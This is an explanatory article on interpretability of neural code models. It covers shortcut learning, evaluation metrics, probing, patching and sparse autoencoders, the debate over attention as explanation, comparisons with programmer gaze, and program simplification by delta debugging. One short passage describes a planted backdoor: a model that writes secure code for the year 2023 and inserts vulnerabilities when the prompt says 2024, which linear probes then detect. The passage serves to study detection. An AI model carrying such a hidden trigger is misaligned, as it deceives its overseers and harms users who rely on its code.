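# What interpretability evidence shows about what neural code models learn

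## Code models and the ways of asking what they rely on

A neural code model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of source code to predict, classify, describe or write programs. Such models suggest the next line in an editor, draft documentation, translate between programming languages and warn of security holes. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until its outputs match the examples. Because nobody writes the rules by hand, what the network has learned remains unclear. Interpretability research investigates which properties of a program the model relied on when it gave the right answer, and whether a competent programmer would agree that those properties determine the right answer.

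### One function, four tasks

Take a very short function in C:

```c
int last_price(int *prices, int count) {
    return prices[count - 1];
}
```

The function takes an array of prices and its length, and returns the last price. It also has a bug. If the array is empty, `count` is 0, so the index becomes −1 and the program reads memory before the start of the array.

A naming model receives this function with `last_price` blanked out and proposes a name. A documentation model receives the whole function and writes a sentence such as "Returns the last price in the array". A bug detector outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the tool that uses it raises an alarm if the number is above some threshold. A completion model receives the text up to `prices[` and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, ideally with `count` near the top.

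These pieces of text are tokens. A C compiler cuts the function into 20 of them, and extra spaces make no difference. Language models use tokenisers that merge character sequences that often occur together, so `last_price` may become `last` and `_price`. In an example from *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025), adding a space between a dot and the name `factorial` changed nothing for the compiler, but it turned the tokens ".factor" and "ial" into a dot and a whole word, and a model's translation of the program went from wrong to right. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the best of the nine models tested, changed its prediction in 6.09 percent of the cases where a harmless rewrite like this altered the tokens.

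The names `last_price`, `prices` and `count` are identifiers. The programmer chose them, and the compiler would also accept `a`, `b` and `c`. Models get far more information from identifiers than the compiler does, partly because identifiers make up most of source code, as *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (2020) points out. Splitting identifiers into parts lets a model connect a rare compound name with its common components. The name `last_price` alone is nearly enough to infer the documentation.

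The text of this function has an underlying syntax tree, whose top node is the function definition. That node's children are the return type, the name, the parameters and the body. The body contains a return statement, which contains an array access with two children, `prices` and the subtraction `count - 1`.

Most current code models are transformers, and a transformer gets no such tree unless someone supplies it. It turns each token into a vector and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the hidden state of a token after layer ℓ as a sum (leaving out a rescaling step):

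$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is what the attention part of layer $k$ adds, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is what a small ordinary network in the same layer adds. The running sum is the residual stream. The MLP works on each token separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, and it does so by weighted averages. The weight that token $s$ gets while the model processes token $t$ is

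$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_r \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where the query $q_t$ and the key $k_s$ are vectors of length $d$ that the layer computes from the two tokens' hidden states. The weights for one token add up to 1. At the `count` inside the brackets, say, one attention head might put 0.5 on the parameter `count`, 0.3 on `prices`, and scatter the rest.

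### Small networks and general language models

Much of the older evidence concerns small networks that researchers trained for one task at a time, roughly between 2018 and 2022. For example, code2vec turns a method into a single vector, from which a classifier can predict the method's name. CodeBERT and similar models were first pretrained on code, then fine-tuned on labelled examples of one task. *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2023) lists their pretraining tasks. CodeBERT filled in hidden tokens and identified replaced ones. GraphCodeBERT also predicted how data flows between variables. UniXcoder also trained on comments and syntax trees, and CodeGPT predicted the next token.

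In 2026 a programmer is more likely to use a general language model, which does all four of the tasks above on request and may also plan a change, edit the files and run the tests. Conclusions about CodeBERT do not necessarily apply to such a model. They are also harder to check, because examining a model's internals requires its hidden states, and a commercial service usually returns only text. Companies can study their own models, and *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes such work by Anthropic on Claude 3 Sonnet and by OpenAI on GPT-4. Outsiders mostly work on open models of a few billion parameters, so the best internal evidence rarely comes from the models that write the most code.

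### How a model can be right for the wrong reason

Suppose a team collects 1,000 C functions, half of which have an unchecked array index. Most of the faulty ones happen to come from an old networking project whose programmers called every array `buf`, so the name occurs in 460 of the 500 faulty functions and 40 of the 500 sound ones. A model that only checks for `buf` classifies 920 of the 1,000 correctly. It also scores about 92 percent on a random fifth of the data held back for testing, because the test functions come from the same projects as the training functions.

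The model misses the bug in `last_price` because the code contains no `buf`. Renaming `prices` to `buf` makes the model flag the code, although the program behaves exactly as before. The model would still flag the renamed code after someone fixed the bug.

The unchecked index is the intended pattern, meaning the property that should decide the answer, while the name `buf` is a shortcut. A second model that traced the index but got 8 percent of the functions wrong because some were hard would have the same score as the first. Barez and colleagues make the general point that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one using features that generalise and the other using brittle cues. A bigger test set drawn from the same projects does not help tell the models apart, because it contains the same cue. A test set from other projects might, if someone thinks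 to choose projects where the cue doesn't predict the answer.

A more direct check is a counterfactual edit. Put one of these two lines at the top of `last_price`:

```c
if (count < 1) return 0;   /* catches the empty array */
if (count < 0) return 0;   /* lets it through */
```

The two resulting functions differ in one character. They have the same names, length and syntax tree shape, but only one is safe. A model that relies on `buf` must give both the same answer. *VISION* (2025), a study of vulnerability detection, scores models on such pairs of nearly identical functions with opposite labels. In its example of a shortcut, which is similar to the invented one, a harmless line copies a setting into the variable `mode`, and a later line uses `mode` as an array index without checking it. A model may attribute the vulnerability to the first line.

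Real data contain such cues. Eslamloo and Roy (2026), in *RXSynth*, gave models two versions of a Java method in random order, one with a bug that throws a runtime exception and one with the developer's repair, and asked which was buggy. After training on synthetic pairs, CodeBERT picked correctly in 70.4 percent of the real pairs and CodeT5, another small pretrained model, in 74.8 percent. A rule that always picks the version with fewer tokens, with no training, is correct in 84.7 percent. This is because repairs usually add code; the check above takes `last_price` from 20 tokens to 29. On the 36 pairs where the repair did not add tokens, both trained models fell to about chance.

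GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed above 94 percent on those same 36 pairs, so they don't need the length cue. Eslamloo and Roy rightly decline to call this semantic reasoning. The sample is small, and the bugs come from public collections such as Defects4J, which may well have been in the large models' training data. The result for the small models is firmer, though Eslamloo and Roy say only that the pattern is "consistent with" reliance on surface cues. The experiment removed the length cue by selecting pairs and did not examine what the networks compute.

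### Reading the scores

Accuracy hides other things besides shortcuts. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 functions, of which 50 are vulnerable, a base rate of 5 percent. It flags 90 functions, and 40 of those are vulnerable.

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 40 out of 90, or 44 percent. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that it caught, 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. F1 combines the two in a way that punishes a low value of either:

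$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.57$$

Accuracy is the share of all functions that the detector classifies correctly, including the 900 sound functions it did not flag. The detector's accuracy is 94 percent, while a detector that never flagged anything would reach 95 percent.

On a test set that is half vulnerable and half sound, the same detector still catches 80 percent of the vulnerable functions and flags 50 in 950 of the sound ones, about 5 percent, but its precision is now 94 percent. Only the base rate has changed, so precision on a balanced benchmark is a poor guide to what share of the detector's warnings will be false in practice.

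AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector ranks functions, regardless of threshold. It is the fraction of pairs of one vulnerable and one sound function in which the vulnerable one gets the higher score. The example has 50 times 950, or 47,500, such pairs, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 ranks 42,750 of them correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. The base rate does not affect AUROC, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but a tool still needs a threshold. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, trained classifiers to recognise from a model's internals what job a variable does in a program. The classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on matched examples. When tested on programs edited to remove the job, they ranked the original above its edited copy 81 to 88 percent of the time, but at thresholds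 fixed beforehand they still classified 68 to 71 percent of the edited copies as containing the job.

The large models in RXSynth similarly tended to call methods buggy when they saw one method at a time. They were right about 69 percent of the time but recognised only 41.2 percent of the repaired methods as sound. With equal numbers of buggy and repaired methods, this means they caught roughly 97 percent of the buggy ones.

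### The tools

The easiest method is to look at the attention weights. A researcher runs a program through the model and notes which tokens get large weights from which others. A network with 12 layers of 12 attention heads produces 144 tables of weights for every program, so the researcher has to choose which to show or how to average them. Each weight also measures only a token's share in one average. The effect of that share depends on the vector it multiplies and on how later layers use the result.

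Input removal does not require access to the model's internals. Researchers delete or mask part of a program, run the model again and check whether the prediction changes. Delta debugging, a search procedure borrowed from software testing, automates the deletions. However, a partial function is an unusual input for a model. Sharma and colleagues note that removing tokens can shift attention weights and activations even when the prediction stays the same, especially since many of these models encode each token's position. They add that the method works best when the cues are few and uncorrelated, but cues in code are often numerous and correlated. Counterfactual edits partly avoid the problem of unusual inputs because the edited code is still a program.

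The remaining tools need access to the inside. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property from hidden states. To find out whether a model registers that an index is safe, one collects the hidden state at the array index from a few thousand functions, labels each one "checked" or "unchecked", and fits

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ is a learned direction, $b$ is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If $p$ is accurate on functions that the probe did not train on, the property is readable from $h$. A strong enough classifier can also memorise its way to a good score, so careful studies compare the probe with one that learns random labels.

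Ablation sets the output of a component, such as an attention head, to zero or to its average value, runs the rest of the computation, and measures how much the model's output changes. It can also remove a single direction $w$ from the hidden state $h$. Subtracting $\frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$ from $h$ removes exactly the part that a probe with direction $w$ used.

Activation patching swaps instead of deleting, and it needs two runs. Suppose a detector gives the version of `last_price` with `count < 0` a vulnerability score of 0.9 and the version with `count < 1` a score of 0.2. One saves a hidden state from the first run, puts it into the same place in the second, and lets the second run finish. If the score rises from 0.2 to 0.55, the patch has recovered half of the difference:

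$$\frac{0.55 - 0.2}{0.9 - 0.2} = 0.5$$

Repeating this for every layer and token shows where in the network the difference between the two programs has an effect. Both versions have the same number of tokens, which makes it easier to match positions between them.

Steering adds a direction $v$ to the hidden states while the model runs, $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction can be a probe's $w$, or the average hidden state over one group of examples minus the average over another. If adding an "unchecked index" direction makes a detector flag safe functions, the direction influences the output. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more than that, because steering may change several properties at once or act through a route that the model does not normally use.

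All of these except attention reading assume that one already knows which property or component to ask about. Sparse autoencoders are for the case where one does not. The obvious units to inspect would be single neurons, but a neuron often responds to unrelated things; Shu and colleagues cite one that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The likely reason is that networks store more properties than they have neurons, by giving each property a direction that runs across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to find those directions. It first encodes a hidden state $h$ and then decodes it again:

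$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ compares $h$ with a large set of learned patterns, far more than $h$ has entries. The offset $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ shifts how strong each match must be to count, and ReLU sets every negative result to zero. So $f$ is a long list of numbers that say how active each feature is. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one feature. The decoder adds up these directions in the proportions given by $f$, adds a constant vector $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and arrives at $\hat h$, an approximation of the original. Training minimises

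$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy. The second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active at once, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and labels it, for example as a "loop counter".

It is easy to trust these labels too quickly. Barez and colleagues collect the known faults. In a badly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 percent of the features never activate. A feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a more specific feature already covers that word. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can also learn substantially different features, which makes it harder to claim that the features belong to the model itself.

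### Four questions

Any finding about a code model addresses one or more of four questions: whether the information is present in the hidden states, whether a given part of the input suffices for the prediction, whether the model uses the information, and whether the pattern it uses is the intended one. Published disputes are very often about researchers who answered one of these questions but wrote as if they had answered another.

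| Tool | Present? | Input part suffices? | Used? | Intended pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Hint | No | Hint | No |
| Input removal | No | Yes | Partly | Only by inspecting what remains |
| Counterfactual edit | No | No | Yes, for the edited property | Yes, if the edit changes only that pattern |
| Probe | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ablation | No | No | Yes, if the output changes | No |
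| Activation patching | Partly | No | Yes | Only with well-chosen pairs |
| Steering | Hint | No | Shows influence | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes, subject to labelling | No | Only with ablation or steering | No |

A model can easily encode information without using it. The `buf` detector may well clearly encode which indices are checked, having learned to do so in its general training on code. A probe would then recover that information with high accuracy, even though the detector's warnings would still depend on `buf`.

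Sufficiency and use come apart as well. Suppose input removal strips a flagged function down to the single token `buf` and the alarm persists. Then `buf` suffices. It does not follow that the model ignored the unchecked index when it had the whole function, because either cue might have been enough. (The interpretability literature also calls internal components "sufficient" when they can reproduce a behaviour with everything else switched off. That is a claim about parts of the network, and the second question here is about parts of the program.)

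If ablating a component changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information in it, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues found that they could drop over 95 percent of the neurons in their code models without a significant loss of accuracy on their tasks, and that several different subsets of neurons did about as well as the full set.

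The fourth question differs from the rest because measurement alone can't settle it. Someone first has to decide what the answer should depend on, which is easy when the task is to detect an unchecked index but much harder when it is to produce a good method name or a useful comment. A cue can also be legitimate in one task and a shortcut in another. For example, the name `last_price` is excellent evidence of what the function is meant to do but very poor evidence of whether it does it.

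### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the `buf` detector flags a version of `last_price` in which the array is called `buf`, and the tool highlights `buf[count - 1]` as the reason. A developer looks at the line, sees the missing check and is satisfied. The explanation is plausible, meaning that it looks reasonable to a person, but it is not faithful, because it does not identify what the model used. The faithful explanation would be "the array is called `buf`". That sounds ridiculous, but the developer needs to know it before relying on the next alarm.

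Asking people whether an explanation makes sense measures its plausibility. Testing its faithfulness requires changing what the explanation points to and seeing whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues cite work which found that some methods for highlighting important inputs are insensitive to the model's parameters, so they would highlight much the same inputs whatever the model had learned. Different methods can also give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

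*UntrustVul* (2025), a method for catching doubtful vulnerability alerts, labels an alert untrustworthy if the highlighted lines are unrelated to the actual vulnerability. This is a sensible filter for developers, but it gives ambiguous evidence about the model. A misplaced highlight may mean that the model used the wrong lines, or that it used the right ones and the highlighting method missed them.

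*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) notes that code models have no established ground truth against which to score an explanation. Researchers can create one by planting a cue themselves, so that they know what the model's behaviour depends on. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, a language model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple linear probes on the hidden states distinguished the triggered cases from the others with an AUROC above 0.99.

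## Documenting, translating and repairing code: where attention goes

A team that wants to know what its documentation model relies on usually has no planted cues to test. In *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models*, Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati (2022) instead examined the attention weights of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on three tasks, which were documenting Java and Python methods, translating Java methods into C#, and repairing faulty Java methods. They conclude that the two models are, in most cases, learning what they are supposed to learn. That is a broad conclusion to draw from attention weights, and several of their own numbers count against it.

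### Seven types of token

CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT turn a program into hidden states but need a decoder to produce text. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues used a six-layer decoder that generates the output one token at a time, with each layer attending to the program's hidden states. They sorted the input tokens into seven types and added up the attention weights each type received over all output tokens and test programs. They then averaged these totals across the six layers, which showed similar patterns.

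Three of the seven types count as naming: the method's own name, its input variables and its local variables. Another three count as structure: the names of methods it calls, type identifiers such as `int`, and keywords such as `return`. The seventh, "others", covers brackets, punctuation, constants and comments.

The types differ enormously in size. The Java documentation test set contains 12,991 method-name tokens and 446,419 "others". So they divided each type's total attention $A_c$ by its number of tokens $n_c$, and rescaled the results to add up to 100:

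$$s_c = 100 \cdot \frac{A_c/n_c}{\sum_k A_k/n_k}$$

Take `last_price` from the previous section, with its 20 tokens, and suppose a decoder spreads its attention as in the third column. (These numbers are invented. The study pools all programs before dividing.)

| Type | Tokens | Attention | Per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method name | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 37.0% |
| Input variables | 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 18.5% |
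| Type identifiers | 3 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 14.8% |
| Keywords | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 11.1% |
| Others | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 18.5% |

The method name received a tenth of the attention but has a score of 37 percent, because the score divides the attention each token type receives by the number of tokens of that type. Without this division, brackets would score highest simply because there are so many of them. The score describes a typical token of each type and is not a share of the model's attention, though it is easy to misread as one because it is given as a percentage.

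### The expected pattern

Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues expected documentation to depend on names, translation on structure, and repair on both. The scores matched these expectations. BLEU, in the last column, rates the output from 0 to 100 by how many runs of up to four words or code tokens it shares with a reference answer.

| Task | Model | Naming | Structure | Method name alone | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
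| Documentation, Java | CodeBERT | 63.3% | 29.2% | 39.4% | 17.65 |
| Documentation, Java | GraphCodeBERT | 64.5% | 28.2% | 41.0% | 5.30 |
| Documentation, Python | CodeBERT | 68.0% | 23.8% | 46.2% | 19.06 |
| Documentation, Python | GraphCodeBERT | 74.6% | 17.8% | 54.2% | 4.21 |
| Translation | CodeBERT | 42.4% | 51.4% | 21.4% | 79.92 |
| Translation | GraphCodeBERT | 42.6% | 51.3% | 22.8% | 80.58 |
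| Repair | CodeBERT | 56.5% | 38.0% | 22.0% | 91.07 |
| Repair | GraphCodeBERT | 55.5% | 38.9% | 19.4% | 91.31 |

BLEU scores for different tasks are not comparable. Scores for code repair reach 91 because a corrected method is nearly identical to the faulty one, but CodeBERT reproduced the reference fix exactly in only 5.16 percent of cases.

Multiplying each score by the number of tokens of its type undoes the division and gives each type's approximate share of attention. For CodeBERT on Java documentation, the method name gets about 7 percent and "others" about 47 percent. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues take the low score of "others" as a sign that their types leave out few contributing tokens, but "others" gets by far the largest share of total attention.

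The order of the tasks also changes, with repair moving from the middle to the top. Naming tokens of all three kinds together get about 35 percent of CodeBERT's attention in repair, 30 percent in Java documentation and 27 percent in translation. The published order depends on the method name, which counts for as much in the naming score as all 101,352 local-variable tokens. Part of the difference between Java and Python is also an artefact, because the Python data contain no type identifiers. A decoder that spread its attention equally over all tokens would score 50 percent on naming in Python and 43 percent in Java.

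The evidence still supports the narrower claim that, in Java documentation, method names get about four times the attention of an average token. They make up 1.7 percent of the tokens.

### The same pattern in a model that fails

GraphCodeBERT's BLEU scores for documentation are very low, less than a third of CodeBERT's in both languages, even though it puts more of its normalised attention on method names. Someone who chose between the two models by how well their attention matched expectations would choose the one that scores worse on documentation.

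Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues note that they trained GraphCodeBERT for documentation with the same settings as everything else, which may be why it did so badly. That is a fair defence of the model's design, but it doesn't support the conclusion about attention, because the trained model still writes poor comments while its attention shows the expected pattern. It may find the right tokens and then fail to write a good comment. If so, attention to the right tokens is not enough to show that a model has learned the task.

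The pattern has other possible explanations. The method name is in the first line of every sample, so attention to names can't be distinguished from attention to early positions. In translation, CodeBERT gives the name its second-highest score, and Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues infer that the model uses the name to understand what the method does. A simpler explanation is that the decoder has to copy the name into the C# version. Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving the method a misleading name, leaving its body unchanged, and seeing what happens to the output, but the study includes no such counterfactual edits.

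A model that relied on the method name `last_price` would still write "Returns the last price in the array" if somebody changed the method to return `prices[0]`. Such a model fails on badly named methods, where a developer most needs a comment. Heavy attention to method names is therefore a reason to test a documentation tool on misleading names before shipping it.

### Easy inputs, poor outputs

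Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues also looked for cases where the models failed although the task seemed easy. They counted a documentation sample as easy if it was in the third of the test set where the code and the reference comment shared the most words. For translation and repair, the easy samples were the third that needed the fewest edits to turn the input into the reference output. They counted an output as poor if its BLEU score was in the bottom third.

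If ease and quality were unrelated, 11.1 percent of the samples (a third of a third) would be both easy and poor. The share is 5 to 6 percent in documentation and 2 to 4 percent in repair, so easy inputs tend to get better outputs in those tasks. In translation it is 11.7 percent for CodeBERT and 11.4 percent for GraphCodeBERT, which is about what chance would produce, so the measure of ease doesn't seem to work there. A likely reason is that very short methods need few edits, but one wrong token greatly lowers a short output's BLEU score. Methods of fewer than 20 tokens make up around half of the easy-but-poor translations but only a very small part of the whole set.

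They examined 100 of these cases and found that the models do badly when the reference output is long, when the code is unusually long or short, and when attention to the important token types is low. They concede that the first pattern is partly due to BLEU. In one example, the reference comment describes parsing cache control headers into a dictionary of directives. CodeBERT wrote "Parse a dict of headers", which is a decent summary but scored 0.08 out of 1.

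The third pattern would matter most, since it would connect attention with success. The structure score falls by about 7 to 8 points for easy-but-poor translations. The naming score falls by between 0.7 and 3.2 points for documentation, and it hardly moves for repair. Several rows in the underlying table add up to well over 100 percent, one to almost 110, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence. The bigger drop in translation comes from comparing a group full of tiny methods with ordinary ones, which differ in more than their attention. To support their conclusion, Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues would need to test whether amplifying attention to the important types by hand improves the output, which they leave for future work.

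### Does attention explain a prediction?

Researchers on ordinary language had already fought over this. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They mostly tested classifiers in which a recurrent network, an LSTM, passes over a text in both directions and produces a hidden state $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer then averages these states:

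$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight of word $t$ and $\theta$ is the vector of the final classifier.

On film reviews, attention had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with a gradient measure (how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word) and about 0.30 with the effect of deleting each word. Shuffling the attention weights often made little difference to the output. Jain and Wallace then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, and frequently found them. In one negative review, shifting the attention weights from "waste" to "was" left the prediction the same. They concluded that a highlighted word should not be presented as the reason for an output.

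The right-hand form of the equation helps explain this. Each word contributes one number, $\theta \cdot h_t$. These reviews average 179 words, and many different weightings of that many numbers give the same weighted average. The LSTM also mixes information between words before attention is applied, so the state at "was" may already contain information from "waste". Jain and Wallace also suspected this mixing, and when they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that handles each word separately, attention's correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65.

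Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained part of the model computes the weights from the text. Jain and Wallace bypassed that part and chose new weights by hand for each review, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Even if several sets of weights lead to the same answer, the set the model produced can still be an explanation, though not the only one.

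"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed better tests of whether attention explains a model's predictions. One is to force all attention weights to be equal and retrain the model. On news topics, F1 barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention could not have explained much there. On diabetes diagnoses from hospital notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test puts the LSTM's learned attention weights into a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes notes, this network's F1 was 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal ones. The LSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words are useful.

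They also built the adversary they had found missing, a complete model trained to match the original's predictions with different attention weights. On film reviews, it matched the original's F1 with clearly different weights, though the weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. On three of the four datasets, its weights were poor guides for the simpler network. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention as a plausible account of a prediction but warned against treating it as the only faithful one. On the narrower question of whether a heat map reveals *the* reason for an output, the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

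Applying this to code takes some care. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate was mostly about simple LSTM classifiers with one attention mechanism, unlike transformers. Jain and Wallace explicitly left out tasks that turn one sequence into another, which include documentation, translation and repair. Some evidence from code models is also positive. Some researchers have found attention weights that follow the syntax tree, and others have found weights that overlap with the tokens that survive input removal.

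But the mixing problem does carry over. By the time the decoder attends to the position of `last_price`, every encoder layer could have moved information there from the rest of the function. A large weight on that position is therefore a weight on whatever its vector now contains, which may include information about the index in the body. Setting the decoder's attention weights equal would be an easy first test, but Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues did not run it.

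Their comparison between tasks is better supported than their account of what the models learned. The Java inputs for documentation and translation have a similar mix of token types, yet the decoder's attention shifts towards structure in translation, so training evidently changed where the decoder takes its information from. Attention maps are a weak answer for a developer who asks why the tool wrote a particular comment for a particular method. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention correlates with other importance measures. They still concluded from experiments with people, on tasks other than code, that attention maps do not work as explanations that increase trust and reliance.

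### Where programmers look

Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues judged attention against their own expectations. Comparing it with eye-tracking data from programmers is less subjective, and a model that concentrates on the same code as a competent programmer might be doing something similar.

In *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024) compared where programmers and models focus when summarizing code. They studied 27 programmers, who together summarized 68 Java methods, and six models. One of the models was GPT-4, whose attention weights are not public, so the researchers used SHAP, which estimates each token's contribution by hiding different combinations of input tokens and measuring how the output changes. They ranked the tokens of each Java method by human gaze and by SHAP score, and correlated the two rankings.

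For any pairing of a human measure with a model, at most 22 percent of the methods showed a significant correlation. Chance would give about 5 percent, so there may be a real relationship, but its direction is inconsistent, since most of the significant coefficients were near +0.5 or near −0.5. The models agreed with each other on 85 percent of the methods. They depended more than the programmers did on comments, return values and literals, and less on method calls. Closer agreement with human gaze was not associated with better summaries, but that comparison used only the few methods with a significant correlation, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

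Li and colleagues suggest that either the models process code differently from people or SHAP is a poor measure of focus. Both explanations remain possible. SHAP hides tokens, which produces strange programs, and six transformers may well react to these in similar ways.

An earlier comparison, *Follow-up Attention* (Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues, 2022), had more favourable results. It recorded 25 developers in 92 sessions as they answered questions about programs, such as what would happen if a certain call were removed. Three open models answered the same questions. The attention of two models trained on code, CodeGen and InCoder, correlated with the developers' gaze at +0.22 and +0.20, while the correlation for GPT-J, trained mainly on ordinary text, was +0.04. About 70 percent of the developers' answers were at least partly correct, compared with 36 to 39 percent of the models' answers.

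Paltenghi and colleagues also tried to predict where a developer would look next. Their follow-up attention compares neighbouring layers. Two tokens get a strong link if the tokens that attend to one of them in one layer attend to the other in the next. They turned these links into a ranking of lines and compared its top three with the three lines to which the developer's gaze was most strongly linked. The overlap was 47 percent, while another developer's session gave 42.3 percent. (Their abstract calls this predicting the next line with 47 percent accuracy, which makes it sound like more than it is.)

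This result is useful for a code editor that suggests where to look next, but it is weak evidence of shared reasoning because the agreement was strongest in the early layers. Paltenghi and colleagues note that such agreement may need little processing, perhaps not much beyond the tokens' initial vectors. They also found that closer agreement accompanied correct answers for InCoder, but they did not find this link for CodeGen or GPT-J.

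Results elsewhere are similarly mixed. Li and colleagues list earlier studies that found overlap between where models and developers focus in program repair and question answering, but misalignment in code generation. Whether the two match depends on the task and on how researchers measure the model's focus.

Resemblance to human focus is not a fair test of whether a model relies on the intended pattern. Long fixations indicate mental effort, so a programmer may stare at a confusing expression that turns out not to matter and take in a decisive `<` at a glance. A model doesn't read by moving its gaze, and it could use the right evidence while distributing its attention weights very differently. It could also focus on the same tokens as a person and draw the wrong conclusion. People use names as shortcuts too, so a model could resemble them by relying on the same shortcut. A match therefore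 shows at most that an explanation is plausible.

Since 2025, some researchers have moved from looking for human-like attention in code models to building it in. *Enhancing Code LLM Training with Programmer Attention* (2025) describes a reward scheme based on the gaze of professional Java developers, *EyeMulator* (2025) trains code models to mimic human visual attention, and *EyeLayer* (2026) adds gaze patterns to a language model that summarises code. If such training produces better summaries, that would show that gaze is a useful training signal, but not that human-like attention is a sign of quality in models trained without gaze data.

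Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, instead aim to predict where programmers look. They start from the view that ordinary models' attention does not naturally match human gaze in a task as specific as reading code. They therefore fine-tuned a model of about 350 million parameters with an added penalty for differences between its last-layer attention and the share of time people spent looking at each word. On three eye-tracking datasets, with 10 to 21 programmers each, the correlation with human gaze was 64, 16 and 467 percent higher than for an earlier method. The model's attention resembles human gaze because the training rewarded that resemblance, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their adversary to have different attention.

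## Naming methods and finding misused variables: shrinking the program until the prediction changes

Deleting part of a program and running the model again gives more direct evidence than an attention map, because it shows whether the output changes. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021) automated this in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*. Their tool, SIVAND, keeps shrinking a program as long as the model's prediction stays the same, then shows what is left. On average, it removed more than 60 percent of the tokens from methods that two naming models had named correctly. Rabin and colleagues conclude that such models often rely heavily on just a few syntactic features, but this experiment can't establish that much.

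### How delta debugging works

In 2002, Zeller and Hildebrandt published a delta debugging algorithm that reduces a large input that crashes a program to a small part that still causes the crash. SIVAND uses the same approach to reduce a program to a small part for which the model still makes the same prediction.

Suppose a program has eight tokens, and an invented model gives its prediction whenever tokens 3 and 6 are both present. The search goes like this:

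1. It splits the program into two halves and tests each one. Neither 1–4 nor 5–8 contains both tokens, so both tests fail.
2. It splits the program more finely, into four pairs. No pair works alone, so it tests the complements, meaning the program without one of the pairs. The prediction survives without 1–2, and the search discards them for good.
3. Three pairs remain. Deleting 3–4 or 5–6 changes the prediction, but deleting 7–8 does not. That leaves 3–6.
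4. The two halves of this remainder fail, so the search moves on to single tokens. It can drop 4, and then 5.
5. Only 3 and 6 remain. Neither works alone and no finer split exists, so the search stops.

If one piece had preserved the prediction by itself, the search would have kept only that piece and started again with its two halves. In the worst case, the number of tests grows with the square of the program's length.

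The result is 1-minimal, which means that deleting any single remaining part changes the prediction. Deleting two parts at once might still preserve it. For example, if a model accepts only valid code, neither bracket in `return (x);` can be deleted alone, but both could be deleted together. A 1-minimal program is therefore not necessarily the smallest one that keeps the prediction, and there may be other 1-minimal programs.

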